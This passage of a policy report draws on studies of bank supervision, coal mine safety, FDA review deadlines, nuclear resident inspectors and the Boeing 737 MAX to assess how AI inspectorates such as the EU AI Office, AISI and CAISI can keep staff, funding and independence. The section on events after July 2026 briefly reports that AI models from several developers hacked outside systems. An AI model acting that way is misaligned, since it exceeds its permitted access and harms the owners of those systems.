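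Even mild post-employment restrictions affect how officials behave. American law restricts some federal officials more tightly once their salaries pass a threshold. In "Closing the Revolving Door" (2022), the economists Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that salaries bunched just below that threshold, which suggests that some officials gave up pay to avoid the tighter restrictions. The bunching was greatest in powerful agencies that deal often with high-paying industries. Strict restrictions might well lead some people to refuse a government job altogether.

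Regulators already have trouble keeping people. According to the CVs that Lucca and colleagues collected, 88 per cent of those who entered bank regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, but only 64 per cent of those who entered two decades later did. If people left at a steady rate, annual departures rose from about 4 to 14 per cent. The real change may be smaller, because people with long careers may leave a short job from 1988 off their CVs. Better-educated staff left sooner, and departures rose when the economy was strong. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* warns that restricting moves could make it even harder to attract and keep the best people. This problem is probably worse for AI inspectorates, which are trying to hire during an AI boom.

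Governments can pay departing staff to wait before joining a developer. If ten testers a year left CAISSI and each received $250,000 to stay away from developers for a year, this would cost $2.5 million, a quarter of what Congress allowed the centre in fiscal 2026. A three-month wait would cost about $625,000 and could still give the centre enough time to replace its test questions. Without such pay, few people with million-dollar offers would take a government job that ended in a year without income. But the salary data and CVs cannot show whether a cooling-off rule makes inspectors stricter, so its benefit is much less certain than its cost.

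### Two supervisors for nearly 500 thrifts

An agency often loses staff for reasons that also affect the companies it oversees. A recession, for example, can shrink a regulator's budget and weaken banks at the same time. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) examines a case in which a regulator lost staff when its office moved to Dallas. The official reason for the move was that Dallas had a better airport, which was unrelated to the condition of the banks.

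In 1983 the federal body that supervised savings and loan associations, or "thrifts", in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. Thrifts took deposits and mainly made home loans. Texas had wanted the office for decades, but Arkansas's politicians had blocked the move until their influence declined. The body moved within months and gave its staff little help relocating. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Most of the rest were clerks or junior assistants.

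Two field agents, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, split responsibility for almost 500 thrifts by territory. Later in the decade, a normal load was no more than three thrifts per supervisor. A separate staff of examiners, who checked the thrifts' books but had little authority to demand changes, lost fewer people at first. Examinations still fell by 28 per cent, and many went from several days to less than one. A federal drive to cut staff then slowed the hiring of replacements, and normal supervision did not return for about two years.

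Thrifts had recently gained the right to make riskier loans for commercial property and construction. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which operated under the same rules. After the move, the share of assets in these riskier investments rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, and by the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, improved slightly compared with thrifts elsewhere, but only because they used accounting devices more. Without those devices, their capital was lower by about 1 per cent of assets.

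The local economy is unlikely to explain the result. Texas had an oil and property boom at the time, but the result is nearly the same without Texas. It also appears in a comparison of thrifts in Arkansas with those in Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. Commercial banks in the same district, which had different supervisors, did not increase their risky lending in the same way.

In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Although these staff did not know the local thrifts, the build-up of extra risk stopped when they arrived. They and the local staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

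Kandrac and Schlusche attribute roughly 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, and estimate that these cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion. Their calculation, which they call naive, relies on the average cost of a failure. A bonus of $100,000 for each of the 37 people who resigned, a huge sum in 1983, would have cost $3.7 million in total. If the bonuses had persuaded people to move, they would have been worth paying even if the loss estimate were a hundred times too high.

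The AI Office's safety unit had 36 people in July 2026, fewer than the Little Rock division had before the move. If it lost the same proportion of its staff, it would have eight left. This is a good reason to pay for retention before a crisis, and to ask how many people would follow an office if it moved. Any study of moving the American centre out of NIST, as the House bill proposes, should include that question.

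The natural experiment involved losing nearly every supervisor at once, so it cannot show what would happen if three or four people left a unit of 36. Thrifts also had unusually strong reasons to gamble, because many had almost no capital left. Their owners would keep the profits if a risk succeeded, while the insurance fund would bear most of the losses if it failed. A rich AI developer has more of its own money to lose, though other people could still bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. An AI inspectorate that lost its staff would also have no equivalent of the eleven sister offices from which to borrow replacements.

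### What extra attention achieves

Smaller differences in supervision also seem to matter, though the evidence is weaker. Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts supervises the banks based there and gives most attention to the largest. A medium-sized bank may therefore get more attention than a similar bank in a district with larger banks. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that the five largest banks in a district received 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

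Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used this pattern to compare similar banks. The share of troubled loans was roughly 15 to 25 per cent lower at the top-ranked banks. They estimated that 20 per cent more supervisory hours was associated with 9 to 10 per cent less volatile earnings. The more heavily supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly, which counts against the common complaint that supervision holds companies back.

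Many economists remain unconvinced that bank supervision works. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, call its effectiveness "hotly debated", citing delays that made crises more expensive and failures to see risks. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that the biggest bank in a district may differ from its match elsewhere in ways they could not measure, such as facing weaker competition. Hirtle and both colleagues worked for the New York Fed, which supervises banks itself. That is no reason to dismiss their study, but a similar result from outside researchers would be reassuring.

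Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) followed the banks over time and found that the differences appeared mainly in recessions. A government that cut supervision in a good year might therefore see no harm until the next downturn. Similarly, if an AI inspectorate lost a fifth of its staff in a quiet year, ministers might conclude that it had never needed them. But an AI inspectorate cannot use the banking figures to work out how many hours it needs, because nobody has a measure of AI risk as regular as a bank's bad loans.

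### Familiarity and rotation

Inspectors who know a site well may find more problems, but they may also become attached to the people there or stop looking closely. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A private auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands checking whether their suppliers were breaking rules on matters such as child labour, wages and safety.

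Auditors reported fewer violations when at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, according to Toffel (2015). The researchers compared audits of the same factory and allowed for the number of earlier audits, so gradual improvement at the factory is unlikely to explain the whole difference. They also allowed for who paid for the audit and whether it was announced. But no second team checked the results, whereas engineering colleges did so in Gujarat. Returning auditors may have overlooked real problems, or may have learned which apparent problems were trivial.

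Teams with less experience also reported fewer violations. Among teams whose members were all about 30 or younger, the estimates imply that a team whose longest-serving member had worked for the company for five years would report about 18 per cent more violations than one whose longest-serving member had worked there for one year. Ideally, therefore, inspectors should rotate between the companies they inspect but stay in the inspectorate. A large agency can do this easily. A unit with only two biologists can swap them between developers, but a second swap a few years later will return each to the developer they started with.

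Whole agencies can also rotate. In the US, a state and a federal supervisor take turns examining each state-chartered bank, on a schedule fixed by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how two agencies treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks' safety ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners, which suggests that some had delayed admitting problems until the stricter examiner arrived.

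American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax* reports that where the Federal Reserve was the federal examiner, it made 76 per cent of the downgrades. State regulators objected that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. That could look like a conflict of interest, and a stricter examiner is not necessarily a more accurate one. But Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2013 that a state regulator's relative leniency towards a bank predicted severe distress at that bank later, so at least some of the leniency was probably a mistake.

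In the 2012 version of the study, the researchers thought industry capture might account for some of the difference. In a version a year later, they found no support for the revolving door as a cause and instead emphasised state regulators' concern for the local economy and differences in staff and money. Lucca and colleagues point out that state regulators who gave harsher ratings were more likely to move to the private sector.

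AISI and CAISI could take turns leading evaluations of the same developer's models. If one agency kept finding more problems than the other, both would have reason to ask why. Rotation would be more fragile here than in banking, because a bank is legally required to accept whichever examiner comes next, while a developer can stop cooperating with the stricter agency.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

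Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants are perhaps the closest precedent for embedded evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting them in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It normally assigns at least two to a site. They are government employees who work at the plant every day, so they can watch a repair or a shift change as well as read about it afterwards.

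Federal regulations require a nuclear plant's owner to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspectors rent-free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An evaluator embedded at an AI developer currently depends on the company's promise for this kind of access. The NRC example shows that a government can require such access by law and that an industry can operate under that requirement for decades.

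The NRC normally limits an inspector to seven years at one plant. That may suit a reactor that changes slowly and operates for 40 years or more, but it would be long for AI. Seven years before late 2026, OpenAI had just released the full GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. Two or three years might be long enough for an evaluator to understand a developer and short enough to prevent the closest attachments. An AI inspectorate would also have only a handful of companies to rotate its evaluators among, while the NRC has more than 50 sites.

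The NRC set the seven-year limit by judgement, not by experiment. It posts resident inspectors to every operating plant, so researchers have no comparable plants without them. The programme is good evidence that resident inspection is practical, but much weaker evidence about how long an inspector can stay before becoming too friendly with plant staff.

### When companies pay the regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. Fee funding can give an agency a steadier income than annual appropriations, and it spares taxpayers the cost of overseeing a profitable industry. But it also gives the agency a reason to please the companies that pay the fees.

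In "Funding and Incentives of Regulators", a working paper first circulated in 2014, Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found that American bank regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid them more in fees. Many banks pay a fee that rises with their assets, so the researchers used the structure of the fees to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the bank's size. Kandrac and Schlusche cite the paper as evidence that banks respond to lenient supervision by putting off corrective action until their risks turn into losses.

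The result may not fully apply to AI. An American bank could switch regulators by changing its charter, and would then pay its fees to the new regulator, but a developer that sells its models in the EU cannot choose a different AI Office. It can threaten to leave the European market, but leaving would usually cost it far more than the fee.

The way a government divides a levy among developers could greatly affect how much its inspectorate depends on any one of them. Suppose there are six developers, one with revenue of €300 billion and five with €20 billion each. If the levy were proportional to revenue, the largest company would provide three-quarters of the inspectorate's money. If all six paid the same amount, each would provide a sixth, though the smaller ones would have some reason to complain. The government could also collect the levy in proportion to revenue but pay it into the general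 budget, with the legislature fixing the inspectorate's income for several years at a time. A developer's growth or departure would then have no immediate effect on the inspectorate. This would protect the inspectorate from developers better than from politicians, because the legislature could still cut its funding.

### Fees that came with deadlines

Companies may also want something in return for their fees. In 1992 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies for reviewing new medicines. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and in exchange accepted targets for how quickly it would decide.

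In "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those months had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and about 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious safety warning. The first estimate is very uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and the true ratio could plausibly have been as low as 1.3 or as high as about 28.

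FDA staff replied in the same journal that the researchers had some approval dates wrong and that the agency's own data did not support their conclusion. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors but defended the main finding. In 2012, Carpenter and different co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence suggested that deadlines reduce reviewers' discussion late in the process. The dispute leaves the size of the effect in doubt, but the later study makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to wrong dates.

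Neither study shows that industry fees made the FDA lenient. The fees and the deadlines were introduced together, and a deadline could have the same effect in an agency funded entirely by taxpayers. Deadlines also have benefits, since patients may die waiting for a useful drug. The extra reviewers probably helped the agency work faster without making its reviews less thorough.

For an AI inspectorate, the timetable therefore matters at least as much as the source of the money. A developer that gives examiners two weeks with an unreleased model sets their deadline, even if it pays them nothing. They may have to either report a worrying result they have not had time to confirm or leave it out. A better rule would start the review period only when examiners had full access to the model, and would let them extend it to investigate a specific finding. AISI and CAISI could request such terms but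 not require them.

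## Regulators after disasters and publicity: statistical studies and the AI response so far

A disaster can bring an inspectorate money, new powers and public support, but the public may lose interest, as Downs predicted, before the agency has learned to use the money and powers. American coal mining is a good place to look for this pattern. Congress passed major mine safety laws in 1952, 1969 and 1977, each after an accident that killed more than 75 people. It passed another after a series of accidents in 2006. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal inspectorate, also publishes records of accidents and inspections at each mine, so researchers can see what changed and for how long.

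### Coal mines near a disaster

In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (2015, revised 2018), Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied underground mines in states where another mine had a disaster, which they defined as an accident that killed at least five people. They found five disasters between 2000 and 2014. They excluded the five mines where these happened and compared each remaining mine with its own record at other times, controlling for nationwide changes.

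In the second year after a disaster, less severe accidents (those that caused no death or permanent disability) were 18 per cent lower at these mines, and deaths were 80 per cent lower. Coal output per hour worked fell by 11 per cent.

The estimated fall in deaths is shaky. Excluding disasters, 227 miners died in underground coal mines over the whole period, so an estimate for a few states in a few years depends on a small number of deaths. Death rates in those states were also unusually low in some quarters before the disasters, so the researchers urge caution. The fall in less severe accidents is more believable, because the rate of those accidents showed no similar dips before the disasters. An earlier version of the paper by Gowrisankaran and colleagues put the falls at 23 per cent for less severe accidents and 68 per cent for deaths.

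Extra inspections do not explain the improvement. MSHA did not visit the other mines in the state more often, spend longer there or impose higher penalties. Gowrisankaran and colleagues suggest that MSHA could not have stepped up enforcement widely without a bigger budget, which Congress takes a long time to approve. The companies seem to have reacted on their own. The number of coal-mining managers in the state rose by more than 40 per cent in the second year, although this estimate is based on only four disasters and includes surface mines. People in the affected states also searched online for "mining accident" far more than usual. Mine owners probably expected the public and the authorities to be less forgiving of the next accident.

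But the study compares states with one another, so it would miss anything MSHA did nationwide, such as hiring more inspectors. It shows only that a local disaster did not bring extra local inspection.

Beyond two years, the researchers no longer found an effect on any kind of accident, but they found weak evidence that productivity stayed lower. They calculate that in the second year mines lost output worth $4.84 per hour worked and gained safety worth $1.93. The $1.93 includes nothing for making another disaster less likely, because the sample excludes every mine that had a disaster. Most people would want the extra caution to prevent disasters, so these figures give a government only limited reason to worry about overreacting to a crisis.

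*Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) finds a similar effect from tougher enforcement. It examines a penalty of up to about $220,000 that Congress created in 2006 for "flagrant" violations. After MSHA imposed the penalty, injuries fell by 20 per cent and miners' productivity by 6 per cent. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries, a much smaller gap than after a disaster.

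### The inspectors hired after 2006

After three mine accidents in 2006, Congress paid for more inspectors, and MSHA increased its coal enforcement staff by 162, or 28 per cent, from 584 at the end of fiscal 2005. On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 men at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, the worst American coal mining disaster in 40 years. The figures below are for District 4, the MSHA regional office responsible for the mine, and come from an internal review by employees from outside that district (MSHA 2012).

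| Fiscal year | Enforcement staff in District 4 | Of whom trainees | Average years as a qualified inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 102 | 17 | 12.3 |
| 2006 | 112 | 23 | 10.4 |
| 2007 | 132 | 44 | 8.4 |
| 2008 | 131 | 19 | 5.5 |
| 2009 | 139 | 25 | 5.6 |
| 2010 (to 31 March) | 139 | 12 | 5.2 |

The office had 36 per cent more staff in 2010 than in 2005, but multiplying staff by average experience suggests that its staff's combined experience had fallen by roughly 40 per cent. New recruits need about two years of classes and supervised work to become fully trained inspectors. After years of budget cuts, District 4 had too few experienced people left to supervise them. In March 2010 a trainee visited Upper Big Branch with an inspector who had qualified five months earlier and had not finished the training course himself.

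All but one of the lead inspectors at the mine had joined after the 2006 accidents, and their experience ranged from 13 to 52 months. In the 18 months before the explosion, District 4 found 684 violations there and MSHA proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties. In fiscal 2009 the mine received more citations and orders for "unwarrantable" failures than any other in the country. Anyone who judged the inspectors by the number of violations they found would have thought them among the best in the agency, but they missed whole areas of the mine and dangerous accumulations of coal dust. They inspected one passage four times without noticing that the company had not installed the required roof supports.

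District 4 had also lost knowledge when staff left. In 2004 methane flooded into part of the mine through cracks in the floor, and MSHA's engineers described ways to reduce the danger, but nobody added them to the mine's ventilation plan. Between June 2003 and July 2004, four people served in turn as temporary district manager, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *MSHA internal review team releases report on agency's actions*. By the time the company submitted a new plan in 2009, the two officials who knew about the methane had left their positions, the engineers' reports were not in the files, and the staff reviewing the plan had never heard of the problem.

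The internal review blamed the company for the explosion and found no evidence that MSHA had caused it. The company had warned its foremen when inspectors arrived, so they could fix violations before the inspectors saw them, and had recorded hazards in private production reports instead of the books that inspectors read. The Labor Secretary asked four experts, the Independent Assessment Panel, to check the review. In *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), the panel accepted that the company was responsible. But it thought the review had understated what better inspection could have done, since the company could not have hidden coal dust throughout a mine. It concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

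Even so, District 4 would probably have done worse without the hiring. In 2005 it had 102 people and was already struggling to complete its required inspections. The damage came from the years of cuts before 2006, and four years of extra money had not repaired it.

If the people the AI Office hires in 2027 also needed two years to train, they would be fully trained for at most four of the six years their contracts allow. A specialist who has already tested models might need less time, but would still have to learn the law and how each developer works. Recruiting a small group every year would make training easier, because each group could learn from the one before.

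Official reviews do not guarantee improvement either. The review of Upper Big Branch made 100 recommendations, which the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2013) followed up in an audit. MSHA reported in its *Corrective Action Plan* that it had addressed all the recommendations by the end of 2013. But Ken Ward Jr., a mining reporter quoted in In These Times' *Two Years After Massey Disaster, Mine Safety Agency Owns Up to Problems*, said that about a dozen earlier reviews over two decades had found much the same problems. MSHA admitted in its own review that its previous corrections had often failed to stop problems from recurring.

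### Publicity as deterrence

An agency that can't quickly get more inspectors can publish more of what its existing inspectors find. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most American workplaces, began issuing press releases about serious violators, generally only when the penalty exceeded a cutoff. Workplaces with penalties slightly above and slightly below the cutoff are probably much alike, so the difference in publicity between them is close to random.

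Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this rule to study how other workplaces responded to a press release. Nearby workplaces in the same industry then complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

OSHA only learns whether a workplace complies when it sends an inspector. If a press release changed which workplaces OSHA inspected, compliance could appear to improve when only the sample had changed. Johnson works through this problem in an appendix. The fall in injuries is reassuring because it does not depend on inspectors counting violations.

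Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved safety to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association noted in an article about the study that the decline of unions and local newspapers might therefore make press releases less effective. AI developers may be more exposed to such reactions than most employers, because their researchers are hard to replace and can easily find another job. But staff who think their employer is being treated unfairly might side with it.

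Where safety records are published also matters. Mine owners registered with the US financial markets regulator have to include their safety records in their financial reports. This puts the records in front of investors, although anyone could already find them elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared these owners' mines with those of other owners and found that the requirement reduced citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent.

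Both studies suggest that when CAISI stopped publishing reports on American models, it may have lost a cheap way to influence developers it cannot fine, as well as transparency. The figure of 210 inspections does not apply to AI, however, because one press release can frighten many small employers who hardly ever see an inspector, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and they already follow one another closely. Publicity also depends on inspections, since OSHA had to find a violation before it could announce one. An AI inspectorate could name the developer and the type of fault without publishing the details an attacker would need.

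### Criticism and visible work

Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, studied how long two enforcement divisions of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to decide on warning letters to companies. Nearly all public criticism of these divisions was for doing too little to protect consumers. The divisions decided faster when coverage of the agency's consumer protection work became more critical, and more slowly when it became more favourable. The strength of the effect depended on how prominent the coverage was.

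This is good evidence that officials respond to criticism, but the researchers measured how quickly they made decisions, and quick decisions can be bad. Criticism for being too strict might also have had the opposite effect. An AI inspectorate could face both kinds of criticism at once, from people alarmed by a hacking incident and from politicians worried about losing a technological race.

A crisis may also make a company's lobbying less effective. *Regulatory Balancing Acts* covers the FDA's approval of medical devices from 2002 to 2021. Lobbying was associated with faster approval on average, but this association could reverse after product recalls, perhaps because officials became warier of a company they had trusted. Companies choose when to lobby, so the pattern may have other causes.

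Officials may concentrate too much on whatever the public can see. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that MSHA inspected a coal mine 31 per cent more often in the year after a single death there. It probably took the inspectors from other mines nearby. Less severe accidents at the mine fell by 14 per cent in the second year, but deaths and permanent disabilities did not clearly change. A death is evidence about a mine's safety, so some extra attention makes sense, but the results suggest that part of it would have done more good elsewhere.

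Targets can distort work in the same way. The law requires at least four inspections a year at every underground mine, and anyone can check whether MSHA has done them. This minimum protects inspections from budget cuts, but it can lead the agency to neglect work that nobody counts. In October 2004 District 4 moved technical specialists into its routine inspection teams to get the required inspections done. It still completed only 82.4 per cent of them in fiscal 2006, and reviews of ventilation and roof support plans fell behind because the specialists were busy with inspections. District 4 also neglected training, and none of the nine inspectors due for a refresher course before the explosion had attended one.

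An AI inspectorate under pressure after a hacking incident would probably move staff to cybersecurity from work on biological risks or manipulation. Reserving a fixed share of tests for risks that have not been in the news would limit this.

### How reform wears away

John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia University, explained why financial reform weakens after a crisis in "The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank" (2012). Ordinary investors are too numerous and scattered to oppose the banks in normal times. A crash makes them angry enough for ambitious politicians to gain by leading them, and Congress passes a law. The investors then lose interest, but the industry keeps lobbying agencies for milder rules and Congress for exemptions and smaller agency budgets until the next crash. Coffee called this rise and fall a "regulatory sine curve". In 2002, for example, Congress required outside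 audits of listed companies' internal controls. The 2010 law that responded to the next crisis permanently exempted small companies.

Some scholars conclude that laws passed in a panic should expire automatically unless Congress renews them. Coffee disagrees, because a crisis may be the only time reformers can win, and an expiry date would let the industry wait until the public lost interest.

MSHA's staff numbers are a rough test of Coffee's account in another industry. Coal enforcement staff peaked at 1,226 in 1982, five years after the 1977 law, and had fallen by more than half by 2005. This looks like the decline he describes, but coal mining also employed far fewer people by then, so the agency might have shrunk anyway. After the 2006 accidents, staff rose to 748 by March 2010, about three-fifths of the peak. By then the new posts had lasted almost four years. Gowrisankaran and colleagues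 also show that penalties per hour worked rose between 2000 and 2014.

Any erosion was therefore slow. The next serious attempts to loosen workplace safety rules came in 2017. Coal mining deaths almost doubled that year, and some observers blamed weaker enforcement, but deaths are now so rare that one year's change is weak evidence. Each wave of reform also had lasting effects. The four inspections a year remain compulsory, and the death rate in coal mining has fallen to about 4 per cent of its 1900 level, though better technology must explain much of that.

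Coffee's sequence fits the EU's AI Act less well, because no AI disaster led to the Act. The EU also loosened some of its rules before they applied. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The same amendments also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026.

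### What governments did after July 2026

From July 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI models had hacked outside systems. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, mentions incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. She reported on 26 August that the European Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, in its first regulatory move under the AI Act. Some accounts date the requests to 24 August and others to 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Borak's report was published before the 29th.

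The incidents do not explain the timing of the requests. The AI Office's powers began on 2 August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so it could not have sent formal requests much earlier. Mondaq's account also suggests that the 30-odd companies received requests because they had not published summaries of their training data, a reason unrelated to hacking. The incidents are a more plausible reason for the separate set of questions about safety and security. The Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models but did not say whether either was among the 30, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

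By October the Commission had said only that companies had handed over information, and there is no public evidence that the requests have led to a fine or a recall. The lack of either after a few months doesn't indicate failure, because the office has to read the answers, ask further questions and let companies defend themselves.

The table lists the main public responses since the end of July. Some of them would probably have happened without the incidents.

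| Date (2026) | Response | What it added to public inspection | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Reports that the AI Office will expand by 38 people | Nothing yet, because the posts open during 2027 and depend on the budget | AsiaOne; European Commission |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | Legal powers that the EU had agreed in 2024 | Wilson Sonsini |
| About 24 August | First formal requests for information | Information from developers, but no staff or money | Borak; Mondaq |
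| September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | No public inspectors | CNA |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials to coordinate policy, with no statutory authority | Hindustan Times; Stan |
| October | CAISSI and two security agencies publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents | Guidance for developers | NIST, NSA and CISA |

Members of Congress had already requested the American centre's unpublished research and a larger budget for the centre before the incidents. By November its allocation had not changed. Letters and hearings can press officials to act, but they do not provide the money to employ inspectors.

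Britain's AISI changed its security after an incident in its own testing, which should make its tests safer. Its published budget is undated, so readers cannot tell from it whether the government gave the institute more money after July.

None of these responses had clearly added an examiner or increased a budget by the end of November. The information from developers may be the most useful addition so far, provided the AI Office has enough people to read it. A legal duty to report incidents, which the Super Intelligence Force is considering, would also help.

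### Why a few months show so little

In coal mines, less severe accidents did not fall significantly until the third quarter after a disaster, and productivity did not fall significantly until the fifth. Researchers would therefore have found almost no change after four months, but if they had looked only in the second year, they would have found a large improvement and might have assumed it was permanent.

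Staff numbers can mislead in the same way. District 4 had 132 staff in 2007, 30 more than in 2005, but 44 of them were still trainees. An AI inspectorate that reports a large increase in staff in 2027 should also report how many of the new staff have led an inspection and how many experienced examiners have left.

The effects of the AI incidents will also be hard to isolate. Gowrisankaran and colleagues could compare states that had a disaster with states that did not, but the AI incidents became public everywhere at once, so there is no unaffected inspectorate to use as a comparison. The incidents also became public just as the AI Office gained its powers and the American centre was losing its director.

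Later researchers will at least have the staffing and budget figures from mid-2026 as a baseline. A fairer time to check would be the end of 2028, when the people hired in 2027 should be close to fully trained. The EU's next long-term budget starts that year, so it will also be clear by then whether the Commission can afford to keep them.

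## Official inquiries into failed oversight

Official investigators used emails, internal surveys and testimony to find out what regulators had known before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Unlike AISI and CAISI, all these regulators had legal powers over the companies they oversaw.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

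The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new American airliner before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years it has delegated part of this work to manufacturers' employees, who know the aircraft better than officials do. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this arrangement failed. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor set off flight control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

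The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at a manufacturer to act on its behalf, and each had a contact at the agency. Under a programme set up in 2005 and completed in 2009, it authorises the company instead. An experienced company such as Boeing then appoints and manages its own "authorised representatives". Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's technical experts, which spared the experts many routine questions but also kept bad news from them. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer exists.

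An international team of aviation authorities found that the FAA office supervising Boeing had 45 employees for about 1,500 representatives, or one for every 33. Only 24 of the employees were engineers, six of them senior. The team also found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. Other counts put the staff at 42 in 2020 and, according to World of Aviation, 47 in a 2021 audit, so the ratio was similar across the counts.

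The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the work went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated tasks included reviewing safety documents for MCAS. The delegation programme was meant for well-understood, low-risk designs, with the FAA staying directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

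Some of Boeing's representatives had information that the FAA needed. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared the consequences of calling it a new function. Others raised concerns inside Boeing but did not report them to the FAA, often because no rule required it. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme knew of the survey but told the committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

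Boeing controlled its representatives' pay and promotion, so it could reward them for staying silent without using the bribes or promises of later jobs described in Laffont and Tirole's model.

### Why the FAA's own staff did not stop it

Senior FAA managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives two examples, one about the MAX's rudder cables and the other about lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and dissatisfied staff may have been more likely to do so. But 71 per cent of respondents believed that their immediate manager supported safety, which suggests that the problem was with more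 senior managers.

The agency was also reluctant to punish Boeing. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open, covering problems such as tools left inside aircraft and subcontractors who falsified records. It settled them all for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing did not improve. Even the full $36 million was less than 0.05 per cent of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing had made over roughly the period of the violations. The Washington Post reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations under the settlement and that the FAA had not demanded the extra money.

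After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. According to HSToday, the transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its process for assessing risk. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the inspector general's office, found that Boeing and the FAA had also followed the established process in the original certification. But the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old model of aircraft, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An AI inspectorate that measured itself by completed procedures could likewise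 miss serious risks.

The House committee attributed the weak oversight to regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, but investigators for the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee were also critical. They found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. They also thought that FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general.

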